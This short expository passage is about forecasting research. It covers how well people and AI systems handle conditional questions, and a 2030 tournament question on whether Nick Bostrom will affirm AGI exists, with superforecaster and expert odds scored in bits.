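People who forecast events well may still be bad at forecasting what would follow from them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers could run the same comparison on people, using conditional questions whose outcomes will be known within a few years. That would test whether people make good conditional forecasts in general, but not whether their estimates for transformative AI are right.

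The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A Yes would put the experts about 3.2 bits ahead of the superforecasters on this question, while a No would put the superforecasters ahead by only an eighth of a bit. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different long-run views from those who don't.
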